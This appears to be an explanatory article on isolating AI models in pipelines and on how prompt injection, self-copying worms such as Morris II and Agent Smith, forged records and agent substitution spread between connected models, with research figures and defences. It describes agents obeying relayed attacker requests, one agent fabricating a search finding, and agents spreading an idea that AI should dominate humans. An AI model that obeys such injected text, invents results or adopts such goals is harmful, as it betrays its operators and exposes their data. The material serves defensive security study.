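# Isolating AI models by security level, and how attacks spread through connected models

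## What is a model pipeline, and what does it mean to isolate a model in it?

A model pipeline is a set of AI models connected so that the output of one becomes input to another. Companies build pipelines because a large job is often easier to do in parts. For example, one model might read documents and another might act on what they contain. An attack can also spread through these connections. To isolate a model is to limit what it can reach and what can reach it, so that an attacker who controls one model does not automatically control the rest. Security engineers isolated ordinary computers long before language models existed, and much of their practice still applies. Language models add a new risk, because an attacker can sometimes take control of one just by getting it to read something.

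### Models, agents and orchestrators

ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), guidelines from the French national cybersecurity agency, defines an AI model as a neural network and its parameters, the numbers (mostly "weights") that training adjusts. It defines an AI system as all the technical parts of an application that uses a model, including the program that runs the model, the services that users see, the databases and the logs. This distinction matters a good deal for security. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email itself. The software around it sends the email when the model's output calls for one, and a developer can write that software to block the request whatever the model has produced.

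An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for actions such as sending mail or running code. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes how the system processes the model's output, for instance by running a command the model has filled in, and adds the result to the model's next input. Each turn of the loop can therefore bring in outside text, possibly written by a stranger.

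An orchestrator is the model or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other models. Orchestrators vary in how much they let those models decide. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where ordinary code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, where a model chooses the next step. The simplest workflow is a chain in which each model call processes the output of the previous one. In a looser design, a central model breaks up the task, assigns the pieces to worker models and combines their results. Both designs are pipelines, but a pipeline is easier to isolate when code fixes the path, because an engineer can draw every connection before the system starts. If a model chooses the path, a diagram can show at best what might happen. It may also leave out some models, because some systems create new sub-agents in the middle of a task,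 as noted in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

### Why a text can take control of a model

Before a language model answers, the software around it builds a prompt by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any document the model is to work on into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that the model therefore does not distinguish "data" from "instructions".

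In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. David C gives the case of a recruiter whose system tells a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may act on that line as if the recruiter had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user. Indirect injection matters more in a pipeline, where many of the models never interact with a user.

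*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in set notation. I is the set of tokens that the operator issued as instructions, and D is the set of tokens that came from outside. A sound boundary would keep the sets apart, so that D ∩ I = ∅. But the model receives D ∪ I, with nothing to mark which set each token belongs to. Even perfectly separate sources are little help once the software combines them, because the model can't reliably tell where each token came from.

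Telephone networks once had a similar flaw. Switches took their commands over the same channel as the callers' voices, so whistling into a phone could control them. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts how a new signalling system fixed this in the 1980s by giving commands their own channel. Databases had a similar flaw too. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing in the name so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command.

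NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, while David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. They disagree less than it seems, because NIST is talking about the cause, which is much the same for both attacks, and David C is talking about the fix, which language models lack. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both lower the odds of a successful attack, but neither gives the model a separate channel for instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. That is an unproven judgement about how current models work, but it is prudent to assume it when designing a pipeline, since wrongly trusting a model to resist injection usually does more harm than adding protection it didn't need.

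### An office with four models

An office system will serve as the running example. A mail reader reads mail from outside and summarises it. A records model reads payroll data and answers questions about it. A planner, which is the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the other models, and an action model sends mail and changes records. The division resembles the one that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, with separate roles for an "Orchestrator", a "Reader" and an "Actuator". As a directed graph, in which an arrow means that data flows that way, the system looks like this:

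```
outside mail    →  mail reader
mail reader     ⇄  planner
payroll data    →  records model
records model   ⇄  planner
planner         →  action model
action model    →  outgoing mail, payroll data
```

On an ordinary day, a former employee writes to ask for last year's pay statement. The mail reader summarises the request, the planner gets the figures from the records model, and the action model sends the reply.

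Suppose an email contains an attack. Each time the attack passes from one model to the next, it makes one hop. The planner is one hop from the mail reader, and the records model and the action model are two hops away. The attack could reach the payroll data through the models in between, even though no arrow runs from the mail reader to that data.

Bappy and colleagues model a pipeline as a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. They write the result of a task τ as y = (aₙ ∘ … ∘ a₁)(τ), where each agent works on what its predecessors produced, and argue that hostile content accepted at any stage moves forward as trusted input. The office's pipeline, however, has loops. Its planner exchanges text in both directions with the two reading models, and the action model writes to the payroll data, which the records model reads later. A false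 entry made on Monday can therefore reach the planner on Friday, long after the hostile mail has gone from every prompt.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The arrow from outside mail is clearly a trust boundary. The arrow from the mail reader to the planner is easier to overlook because the same company runs both models, but the text it carries may come from a stranger.

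A compromise can spread through a system like this by five routes:

- Messages: the text that a compromised model produces enters the input of the next model, which may act on it.
- Stored files and memory: a model saves an attacker's text in a document, database or long-term memory, and another model reads it later.
- Borrowed permissions: an attacker who may not change a record gets a model that may change it to do so.
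- Shared hardware and serving software: models on the same processor, or behind the same program for answering requests, may leak data to one another or fail together, which is why ANSSI would let models share graphics processors only if their sensitivity and security requirements match.
- Inherited weights or training data: a flaw planted in a model can pass to the models that developers build from it, and NIST cites research in which hidden triggers survived both further training by downstream users and additional safety training.

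An engineer can use the graph to trace messages and stored records along the arrows and to see which model holds which permissions. But the graph doesn't show whether the mail reader and the records model run on the same processor or come from the same tampered base model.

### Isolating execution, information and authority

"Isolated" can mean at least three things, and a system may have any one without the others. Isolation of execution puts models in separate processes or on separate machines, so that a break-in does not spread through shared memory, disks or networks. Isolation of information limits what a model may read and where its output may go. Isolation of authority limits what a model may cause to happen.

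Practical advice tends to combine isolation of execution, information and authority. ANSSI recommends that the training, deployment and production phases of an AI system each have their own networks, servers, storage, accounts and passwords. Separate servers isolate execution, separate storage isolates information, and separate accounts isolate authority. But the recommendation applies only between phases, so two models in production could share all of these resources and still comply.

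Suppose the office goes further and puts each of its four models in a sandbox, a closed environment where a program can access only what its owner allows. The mail reader's sandbox has no internet connection, payroll data or passwords, and its only output is a summary. A stranger then sends an email, disguised as an office notice, that asks for the payroll file to be sent to a certain address. The mail reader includes the request in its summary. This could happen even if the mail reader has not been hijacked, because an accurate summary of the email would mention the request. The planner treats the request as a task, gets the file from the records model and tells the action model to send it.

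No program left its sandbox, and each used only the access it needs for ordinary work. Testing would have to show whether a particular planner would act on such a summary, but the sandboxes would not stop it from doing so, because the attack arrived through the one input the planner's sandbox had to allow.

Sandboxes are still worth having, against other attacks. A hostile attachment might exploit a bug in the mail reader's software and let the attacker run code, and then the sandbox is what keeps that code away from the payroll disk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sketch a scenario of this sort. An attacker compromises a scheduling component inside a customer-support agent, and because the agent runs in a poorly divided environment, goes on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Security engineers call such progress from one compromised part of a system to others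 lateral movement. (The scenario is an illustration and does not record an actual incident.)

To stop the payroll mail, the office has to restrict information or authority. It could keep payroll data away from the planner whenever the planner's input includes text from an outside mail. That would work, but it would also end replies to former employees who want their pay statements. Or it could let the action model send payroll data only to the address already on file for the person concerned. The legitimate request would then go through and the hostile one would fail, unless the attacker first sent a mail that got the action model to change the address on file. So changes of address need a check too, perhaps by a human. ANSSI wants human approval for critical actions, among which it counts banking transactions.

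*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, proposes a more general rule for setting such limits, which is to treat language models as potential attackers and deny them anything one would not give an attacker, above all when they handle untrusted data. It also reports a more flexible rule from an online discussion, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. This is easy to apply to the mail reader, which had hardly any privileges to lose. It is harder to apply to the planner, which reads only a summary written by another model. The content still comes from the stranger, so by the spirit of the rule the planner's privileges should drop as well. This requires keeping track of the text's origin through every rewriting, which is the purpose of the security labels discussed under "How can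 security labels follow data through several models?".

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually classify damage by which of three properties it destroys. The 2004 US federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* takes its definitions of confidentiality and integrity from American law. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who can see information. The office loses confidentiality when the action model sends the payroll file to a stranger.

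Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. The office loses it when an outside email leads the action model to replace an employee's bank account number with the attacker's. ANSSI's definition for AI systems is wider and includes any unexpected change in the system's behaviour. By that definition, a planner that is acting on a stranger's instructions has already lost its integrity, even if no record has changed yet. The wider definition suits a pipeline better because defenders can look for the change in behaviour before any money goes to the attacker.

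The standard reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004* defines a loss of availability as "the disruption of access to or use of information or an information system". For example, an email might make the planner send the records model the same query repeatedly until the office has used up its computing budget, on the day that wages are due. For such cases, ANSSI recommends keeping a procedure for doing the work without the AI system.

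One chain of events can break all three properties. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a small flaw in orchestration makes agents keep replanning and handing off tasks until resources run short. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent and give access to sensitive data. The agencies attribute the result to how the parts were connected, not to any single bug.

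The four models in the office need different protection. The records model mainly needs confidentiality, while the action model mainly needs integrity, since a forged order to it turns directly into a payment or an email. The mail reader holds little worth stealing, but it is the most exposed, and its output deserves no more trust than the mail it came from. A model's security level is the amount of protection it needs, given its data, its permitted actions and its exposure to outsiders. The section "How should models be grouped by security level and function?" covers the rules for assigning levels.

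## How does an attack pass from one model to the next?

An attack passes from one model to the next when a compromised model includes the attacker's request or false information in its output, and the next model uses that output as it would any other. The attacker doesn't need access to the connection between the models because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the compromised model relays the attack over its normal channel. The relayed text also appears to come from a different source. For example, a sentence from a stranger's email can reach the next model as part of a summary from another model in the system.

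### One email, hop by hop

Suppose every model acts on the hostile email from the office example, which asks for the payroll file. The mail reader receives the email in a prompt that labels it as outside mail, then writes in its summary that payroll wants the file sent to a new address.

On the first hop, the software puts this summary into the planner's prompt, where the results of assigned work go. The planner requested the summary, one of the office's own models wrote it, and the planner's standing instructions are to turn such summaries into tasks. Unless the summary identifies the sender as unknown, the planner can't distinguish the stranger's request from a real one.

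On the second hop, the planner writes two orders. The first requests the payroll file from the records model and might not contain a single word of the email. The second directs the action model to send the file to the address from the email. That address is all that remains of the attacker's text, and an order to send mail normally includes an address. A filter that searched the action model's input for injected instructions would find only a valid order from the planner. *A Systematic Survey* reports that sub-agents usually carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them independently.

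*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) traces such failures to designs that treat messages between agents as trusted reasoning by default. Some of that trust comes from the models themselves. *When Child Inherits* (2026) and Bappy and colleagues both cite earlier experiments showing that models that refuse an injected instruction may obey the same instruction when another agent sends it. This trust is most dangerous when the receiving model has more permissions than the sender, a case that *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) emphasizes and the section on borrowed permissions discusses.

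### Prompt Infection

In the office, only the attacker's request survives, not the original wording. An attacker can also try to make every model copy the attack in full. Lee and Tiwari tested this on a line of agents in *Prompt Infection* (2024), and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) credits them with first demonstrating prompts that replicate across connected agents.

The first agent in the line read a PDF, email or web page with the attack hidden in its text. Later agents, with roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer, refined its output. All the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The hidden text overrode the agent's task, assigned jobs to agents by role, carried a shared note for collecting data, and instructed each agent to pass the whole text on. A pipeline normally composes functions a₁ to aₙ that each do a different job. Infection replaces every aᵢ with the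 same function, so the pipeline runs the attacker's program n times.

Lee and Tiwari also tested a simpler attack that didn't copy itself. A document told the first agent to output an instruction, which the second agent then received. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, this attack rarely got past the second agent, and only the replicating version compromised longer chains. When all agents shared the full message history, the replicating attack was 209% more effective than the simpler one with GPT-3.5, but copying raised the success rate by only 13.92% with GPT-4o.

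Data theft was an exception. It required at least three compromised agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the data and one to write code that sent the data out. With a shared history and more than three agents, the simpler attack did 8.48% better on average. Lee and Tiwari suspect that copying the text was an extra burden on agents that already had a complicated job.

The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o is more capable and seemed better at recognising them. Among the failed attacks, GPT-4o had ignored 66% and GPT-3.5 only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the copy, did nothing or ran into an error. Lee and Tiwari take the 66% as a sign of stronger resistance, but the percentage isn't enough to show this without the number of failed attacks. The safer conclusion is that attacks that depend on long instructions work better on models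 that are good at carrying them out. Both models are old now, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

### Tagging messages by origin

Lee and Tiwari's defence was to put the sending agent's name in front of each message, so that the next agent could tell it from a user's request. This reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. The office trace suggests that the tags helped so little because a tag such as "mail reader", though accurate, gives the planner no information about the stranger whose email the mail reader summarised. Lee and Tiwari add that injections can work even when the prompt labels the next passage as an email.

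Tagging worked much better when combined with other defences. Adding an instruction never to modify the user's instructions cut attack success to 3%. Adding marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from users' text, stopped every attack. But marking alone had also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari wrote a counterattack, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. They wrote all their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might bypass the defences. Stopping all the handwritten attacks is therefore only weak evidence that tagging and marking together would stop an attacker who adapts.

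A later design replaces the tag with a signature. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports a test of 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. One defence, which signed messages and tracked where their content came from, reduced injection between agents by 91%. Three others cleaned text at the boundaries between agents, limited each role's tools and watched for unusual message patterns. Together, the four defences reduced overall injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%.

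Text in an email can imitate a tag, but it can't produce a valid signature. A signature proves only who sent the message, though, so in the office the planner would still receive a correctly signed summary of a hostile email. The planner could learn about the stranger from the provenance record instead, but the 91% is for signing and provenance together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of malicious instructions spreading over several hops, which found that defences against the spread can also make the agents worse at working together.

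### Content, delegation and identity boundaries

Bappy and colleagues describe the missing checks more systematically. They model a pipeline as composed functions, in which nothing inspects a message passing from one function to the next. They identify three boundaries that current pipelines leave unchecked.

The content boundary separates data from instructions, which is the condition D ∩ I = ∅ from the previous section. The hostile email violates this condition by placing an instruction among the data.

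The delegation boundary separates a plan from what the agents do. In current frameworks, the plan is only text in a model's prompt. If it were binding, software would reject any run whose steps or order differed from the plan. Suppose the office's plan is to fetch a pay statement, check the address on file and then send the statement. A message claiming that someone has already checked the address might make the planner skip the check.

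The identity boundary separates a real agent from anything else that answers in its place. A process should count as a particular agent only if it passes a check of that agent's credentials. Bappy and colleagues say that current frameworks instead identify an agent by its position in the graph. If the records model fails to respond and the planner tries again, the framework accepts whatever answers the second call as the records model. To exploit this, an attacker must be able to answer the office's internal calls, which takes far more access than sending an email.

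Bappy and colleagues derive four attacks from these boundaries. Prompt injection crosses the content boundary, and agent substitution crosses the identity boundary. Consensus poisoning and plan hijacking both cross the delegation boundary. In consensus poisoning, the orchestrator accepts one compromised agent's answer without comparing it with others. In plan hijacking, a false signal that the work is complete ends the plan early.

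### Do errors in harmless runs reveal weaknesses?

To find these four attacks, Bappy and colleagues went through 147 recorded runs, or traces, from a collection called TRAIL. Nobody had attacked the systems in these traces, but human reviewers had labelled 836 errors in them. Bappy and colleagues kept the types of error that an attacker could plausibly cause, that recurred at the same point in the pipeline, and that spread beyond where they began, which left 452 errors in 108 traces. They then built their own pipeline and ran the matching attacks against it. The table compares the two parts of the study.

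| Attack | Traces with a matching error (of 147) | Attack success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 102 | 0.61–0.72 | The attack travels at least two hops without a flag |
| Consensus poisoning | 78 | 0.79–0.83 | The orchestrator commits without verifying |
| Plan hijacking | 56 | 0.81–0.86 | Compliance with the plan falls below 0.5 |
| Agent substitution | 77 | 0.76–0.78 | Later agents accept the content and forward it |

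Harmless errors are a reasonable guide to which exploitable weaknesses to test for. If a planner skips steps when nobody is interfering, an attacker may well be able to make it skip them. However, the traces are weaker evidence of vulnerability than the counts suggest.

The main example for prompt injection is a trace in which an agent claimed its search agent had found something, although it had never called the search agent. The agent made the finding up, and no outside text overrode its instructions. The trace shows that a pipeline may accept an unsupported claim, which is a real problem but different from prompt injection.

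The evidence for agent substitution has another flaw. Some of the traces come from SWE-Bench Lite, where a single agent carried out programming tasks, so there was no second agent to impersonate. Yet the supposed substitution appeared in 83.9% of those traces, compared with only 44.0% of the traces from GAIA, which used two agents. The errors were cases where an agent retried a failed tool call without checking that the retry had reached the same endpoint.

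All 147 traces also received a perfect security score under TRAIL's own rubric. Bappy and colleagues conclude that existing tools can't detect these vulnerabilities. But one would equally expect perfect scores if no security failure had occurred.

### What happened when the researchers attacked

The attack experiment is better evidence, because in it the researchers actually induced the failures. Their pipeline had ten agents in five layers: an orchestrator, a planner, four agents that did the work (two researchers, an analyst and a coder), two that reviewed it, and two that summarised and validated the result. They ran it on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn, with 20 tasks and three variants of each attack. (They report 1,080 attack runs, but the design as they describe it comes to 720.)

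Without an attack, the pipeline got 80% of the tasks right, and every type of attack lowered that accuracy substantially. Injected and poisoned content travelled four to six hops, while plan hijacking travelled fewer than two because it prevents later agents from running. Once an attack had succeeded, the pipeline rarely recovered, even with two reviewers and a validator downstream. The best recovery rate was 0.22, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under agent substitution, and every model stayed below 0.10 under prompt injection and plan hijacking.

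In Bappy and colleagues' figures, prompt injection had the lowest success rate of the four attacks but reduced accuracy the most, which may be why they call it the most effective. Neither ranking means much, because each attack had its own definition of success. Prompt injection still deserves the most attention, because it needs only a web page or document that an agent will read, while the variants of the other attacks began with a false plan, review or agent already inside the pipeline.

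### Architecture or model?

Bappy and colleagues conclude from this experiment that vulnerability is a property of the architecture and that the choice of model makes only a marginal difference. They say that success rates for prompt injection varied by at most 0.07 between models, while success rates for different attacks varied by 0.25. But their range for prompt injection, 0.61 to 0.72, is a spread of 0.11. More importantly, they tested only one architecture, so the variation between attacks can't show how much the architecture matters. It shows that some attacks work better than others, though the attacks were judged by different standards of success.

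They also give a formal argument. For attack k, let Bₖ(m, e) equal 1 if message m passes the relevant boundary check on connection e of the graph G. They write the probability of success as S = Pr[Bₖ(m, e) = 0] and note that the right-hand side contains no term for the model, but this is only because they assumed that the model makes no difference. Models write the messages, so a model that leaves a hostile request out of its summary changes the distribution of m and therefore changes S.

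In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) varied both the system's design and the model. They tested 13 designs on harmful tasks in a browser, on a desktop and in code generation. In the browser, GPT-4o completed 10% of the tasks as a single agent, 38% when an orchestrator divided the work between two specialists, and 7% when four specialists talked to one another directly. They attribute the higher rate with an orchestrator to specialists seeing only instructions like "click here", which don't reveal the harmful goal. Changing the model mattered about as much. Under the two-specialist design, Llama 70B completed 42% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% under any design.

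Hagag and colleagues found that no layout was safest for every kind of task. An orchestrator with four specialists was the riskiest layout for browser tasks but the safest multi-agent layout for coding tasks. The study covered users who make harmful requests, so its percentages don't apply to attacks injected through documents, where the user is innocent.

Other studies also suggest that the layout of connected agents affects whether attacks succeed. In *ORBIT* (2026), moving from a single agent to a central orchestrator raised attack success for Qwen from 17% to 36%, though layout mattered mainly for models with weaker safety training. *MESA* (2026) found that rings and chains were generally more susceptible to one corrupted message than densely connected layouts, where agents have more chances to correct one another.

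The best support for the architectural view comes from *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), where all the models became about equally vulnerable once the attacker optimised the attack for the system's routing. But the same optimisation also narrowed the differences between layouts, so a determined attacker may be able to overcome a good layout as well as a good model.

### False records and weaker readers

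Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, come closest to separating the two causes. They planted forged records in a store of files and asked coding agents to answer questions from it. Each forgery had two warning signs: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The genuine record stayed in the store, so a careful reader could still find the right answer.

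One test used the commercial product Claude Code with Opus 5 as orchestrator. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it adopted the false answer in 1 of 180 cases. When it had to delegate the reading to a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, the orchestrator adopted the false answer in 75 of 180. When the sub-agent was also Opus 5, the orchestrator never adopted it. The last two arrangements have the same architecture, so the difference between them came from the capability of the model reading the files. But the weaker model did harm only because the architecture put it between the orchestrator and the files. A different forgery in OpenAI's Codex produced a similar pattern, with 0, 44 and 1 errors in 180 cases for the same three arrangements, respectively.

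The attack succeeded partly because the weaker model's reports often left out a warning sign, a missing reference line. Opus 5 detected the missing line in all 180 cases when it opened the forged file itself, but the weaker model's reports mentioned it in only 96. The orchestrator accepted the falsehood in 54 of the 84 cases where the report omitted this warning, compared with 21 of the 96 where the report included it. With a different forgery, however, omitting the warning made no clear difference, so the omissions can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation also takes away the orchestrator's opportunity to check, since it took about half as many steps when it delegated.

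The choice of model hardly mattered further along a pipeline. In a simulated chain, a corrupted worker reported to a second model that saw neither the attack nor the source. Wang and Mannby tested five models in the second position, and the models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When given the source record, the models made no errors in 780 cases. Even a strong model can't correct a report without evidence to compare it with, and the pipeline's architecture determines which models see that evidence.

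These results apply to forgeries that a careful reader would catch. With one other type of forgery, the orchestrator in Codex was wrong in 172 of 180 cases even when it read the files itself, so delegation could add few errors. The results were also noisy, with repeated measurements of the same fact disagreeing 13% of the time.

Explicit instructions hidden in the files failed in every setting that Wang and Mannby tested, while the false records worked. This may also explain why weaker models were the danger in their tests, although Lee and Tiwari had found GPT-4o easier to exploit than GPT-3.5. A model must be able to follow complicated instructions to spread a self-copying prompt, but a forged record works on any model that accepts it as true.

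### From a parked car to the planner

A false record contains no instruction, so an attack can also pass between models that don't use language. In a typical driving system, a perception model turns sensor readings into objects and positions, a second model predicts how those objects will move, and a planner chooses a path. Each model relies on the one before it, much as the office's planner relies on the mail reader.

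*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on systems of this kind. The paper uses "world model" to mean a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action. It describes a study by Lou and colleagues, who placed objects near a parked car so that LiDAR, a laser scanner, gave the driving system a false history of the car's position. The prediction model forecast the car's motion from that history, and the planner changed its plan in response. Lou and colleagues collected real sensor data in physical trials, but they measured only the change of plan, and no vehicle crashed. In another attack, AdvDO, researchers generated false but physically plausible motion histories for other vehicles, and some of the planners they tested then had collisions in simulation.

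Every message in these chains was a set of positions or predicted paths, which the planner could not have treated as a command. Strictly separating data from instructions would not have helped, because the data was false. An attacker could exploit the same weakness in the office by getting a false address into its records.

Wang and colleagues write the full path from an error to its consequences as a chain:

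```
r → Δz → Δp → ΔJ → Δrank → Δa → H → ΔD
```

An error can change the system's estimate of its surroundings, then its predictions, the estimated safety cost of each plan, the ranking of the plans and the action it takes. The action may cause harm, and it also changes the data the system later learns from. Not every attack passes through every step, and an error that reaches one model doesn't always affect the next. In one experiment in the survey, researchers directly corrupted a robot model's predictions, but this had little effect on its performance because its actions hardly depended on them.

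The demonstrated attacks cover only parts of the loop. In one, BadDreamer, researchers poisoned training videos so that a model left a visible rider out of its predictions. A second model trained on top of it then produced worse driving paths, but no vehicle drove them. In another, corrupted inputs to a world model changed what a separate control policy learned, and the effect appeared in simulation. Wang and colleagues call such chains "identifiable but bounded", and say that together they don't show an attack travelling round the entire loop. Showing that would require following one attack through an executed action into new training data, then through another update into the same system's later behaviour.

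## Can an attack copy itself and keep spreading?

An attack can copy itself and keep spreading under the right conditions. Researchers have built laboratory attacks that copied themselves through mail assistants, image-reading agents and chains of chatting agents. In 2026 a Norwegian data scientist built one that spread between documents in Microsoft Copilot for Word, a commercial product. There is much less evidence of spread in the wild. A search of about 700,000 posts on a social network for AI agents found several attempts but no clear case that got past the first hop.

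### What self-replication adds

The payroll theft in the office example ends once the action model has sent the file. For an attack to replicate, its text must make a model act on it and reproduce it, and the copy must end up where another model will read it. The spread stops if, for example, the mail reader obeys a hostile email but leaves most of its wording out of the summary, or copies the wording into a log that no model opens. If every step works, the attacker needs to send only one email and doesn't need to know which models lie beyond the first.

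Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection copied itself along a fixed line of agents, so it stopped at the last one. Security engineers call a self-spreading attack a worm, and it can continue for as long as new agents read its copies.

Copies can travel in messages or in stored files. A copy in a message lasts only until the software clears the conversation, but a copy in a file remains after the session ends, like the false payroll entry in the office example. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses stored files to spread between different agent frameworks without human action. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a similar attack, in which agents treated the hostile text as a legitimate coordination update.

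*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of AI worm, a piece of malware with its own language model. The model worked out how to break into each computer on a contained test network. That model is the attacker's tool, while the other worms in this section get the victim's own model or software to copy them.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented an early example, Morris II, in 2024. It targeted email assistants that keep a searchable store of past messages. When such an assistant drafts a reply, its software retrieves relevant messages from the store and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

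According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the hostile email combined a jailbreak (text meant to make the model ignore its rules), an instruction to copy the email's text into the output, and a malicious payload. The victim's software stored the email automatically and later retrieved it while drafting another message. The model then copied the hostile text into the draft, along with sensitive details from its prompt. When the draft went out, the recipient's assistant stored it too.

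A controlled test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant would have to write to more than five clean assistants, on average, for the worm to grow.

Morris II is a "zero-click" attack, so the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The attack still depends on how the application works, because the assistant must store, retrieve and process the email automatically. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that the researchers did not test Morris II on a publicly available assistant and that nobody had seen it in the wild.

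### Agent Smith and the epidemic equation

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack that spreads through an altered image instead of text, and works out when such an attack grows and when it dies out. The simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text. In each round, software paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asked the other a question. The software picked an image from the questioner's album, sent it with the question, and saved it in the answerer's album.

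Gu and colleagues adjusted an image so that the software would tend to pick it in any conversation and the models that saw it would produce a specific harmful text. The software passed the image on intact, so the models never had to copy anything. Ordinary written instructions, whether in a prompt or inside an image, infected none of the agents.

The equation for the spread follows from counting pairs. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects a clean answerer, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. In a random pair, the questioner carries the image and the answerer doesn't with probability c(1 − c). N agents form N/2 pairs, so the expected number of new carriers per round is (N/2)βc(1 − c). Dividing by N gives the rise in the share of carriers, and subtracting the carriers who recover gives, for a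 large population:

```
dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc
```

While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly (β/2 − γ)c. The infection therefore grows if β > 2γ and dies out if β ≤ 2γ. The factor of 2 arises because only questioners infect others, and a carrier asks the question in half of its rounds. Above the threshold, the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, three quarters of the agents end up as carriers, while raising γ to 0.4 makes the infection die out.

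A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and infects up to β/2 agents per round, so early in an outbreak it causes β/(2γ) new cases. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number. An outbreak grows when it exceeds 1, which is equivalent to the threshold above.

An agent in this model recovers when the hostile image drops out of its album. This eventually happens because each album holds a fixed number of images and discards the oldest to make room for new ones. In one version of the attack, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents producing the harmful text in round 16 from 78% to 54%. With the smaller album, the share still passed 90%, but about five rounds later.

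In some failed runs, the image kept spreading while the harmful output became rare. An operator who watched only for harmful output would have missed most of the models carrying the image.

Above the threshold, the time to infect a population grows only with the logarithm of its size. If every contact infects and no agent recovers, a billion agents take about 14 rounds longer than a million. Gu and colleagues' largest simulation had a million agents, and the attack reached almost all of them before round 32. To save computing, they planted the image in 1,024 agents at the start. By their formula, starting from a single agent would add about 14 rounds under the same ideal conditions. Random pairing also favours the attacker because any agent may meet any other, whereas in the office the mail reader exchanges text only with the planner.

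### Two tests of persuasion

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that spread through ordinary conversation, where a carrier has to persuade the next agent to adopt the text and pass it on. They call an idea or goal that spreads this way a mind virus. To find effective ones, they had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite candidate texts over several generations and kept those that spread best, though they found one of the texts with Claude Code instead. Their results therefore describe texts selected for spreading well.

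In one environment, six coding agents worked on a shared project for 30 turns each. The researchers infected one agent through its system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, and left it only a tool for messaging other agents. They counted another agent as infected if its final memory file clearly advocated the planted idea.

Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was low when the infected agent could message only one teammate, which then had to pass the idea to the others. The texts carrying these ideas had evolved in a team where the infected agent could message everyone, and they often failed to spread beyond the first teammate.

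The other environment, the "virus chain", tested longer spread. Each agent had its own sandbox and met one other agent for a session in which each took ten turns. The software then erased the conversation, so an infection could survive only in files. One file, SOUL.md, described the agent's identity. The agent could edit it, and the software inserted it into the agent's system prompt every time the agent started. The agent saw its other files only if it opened them. This design follows OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

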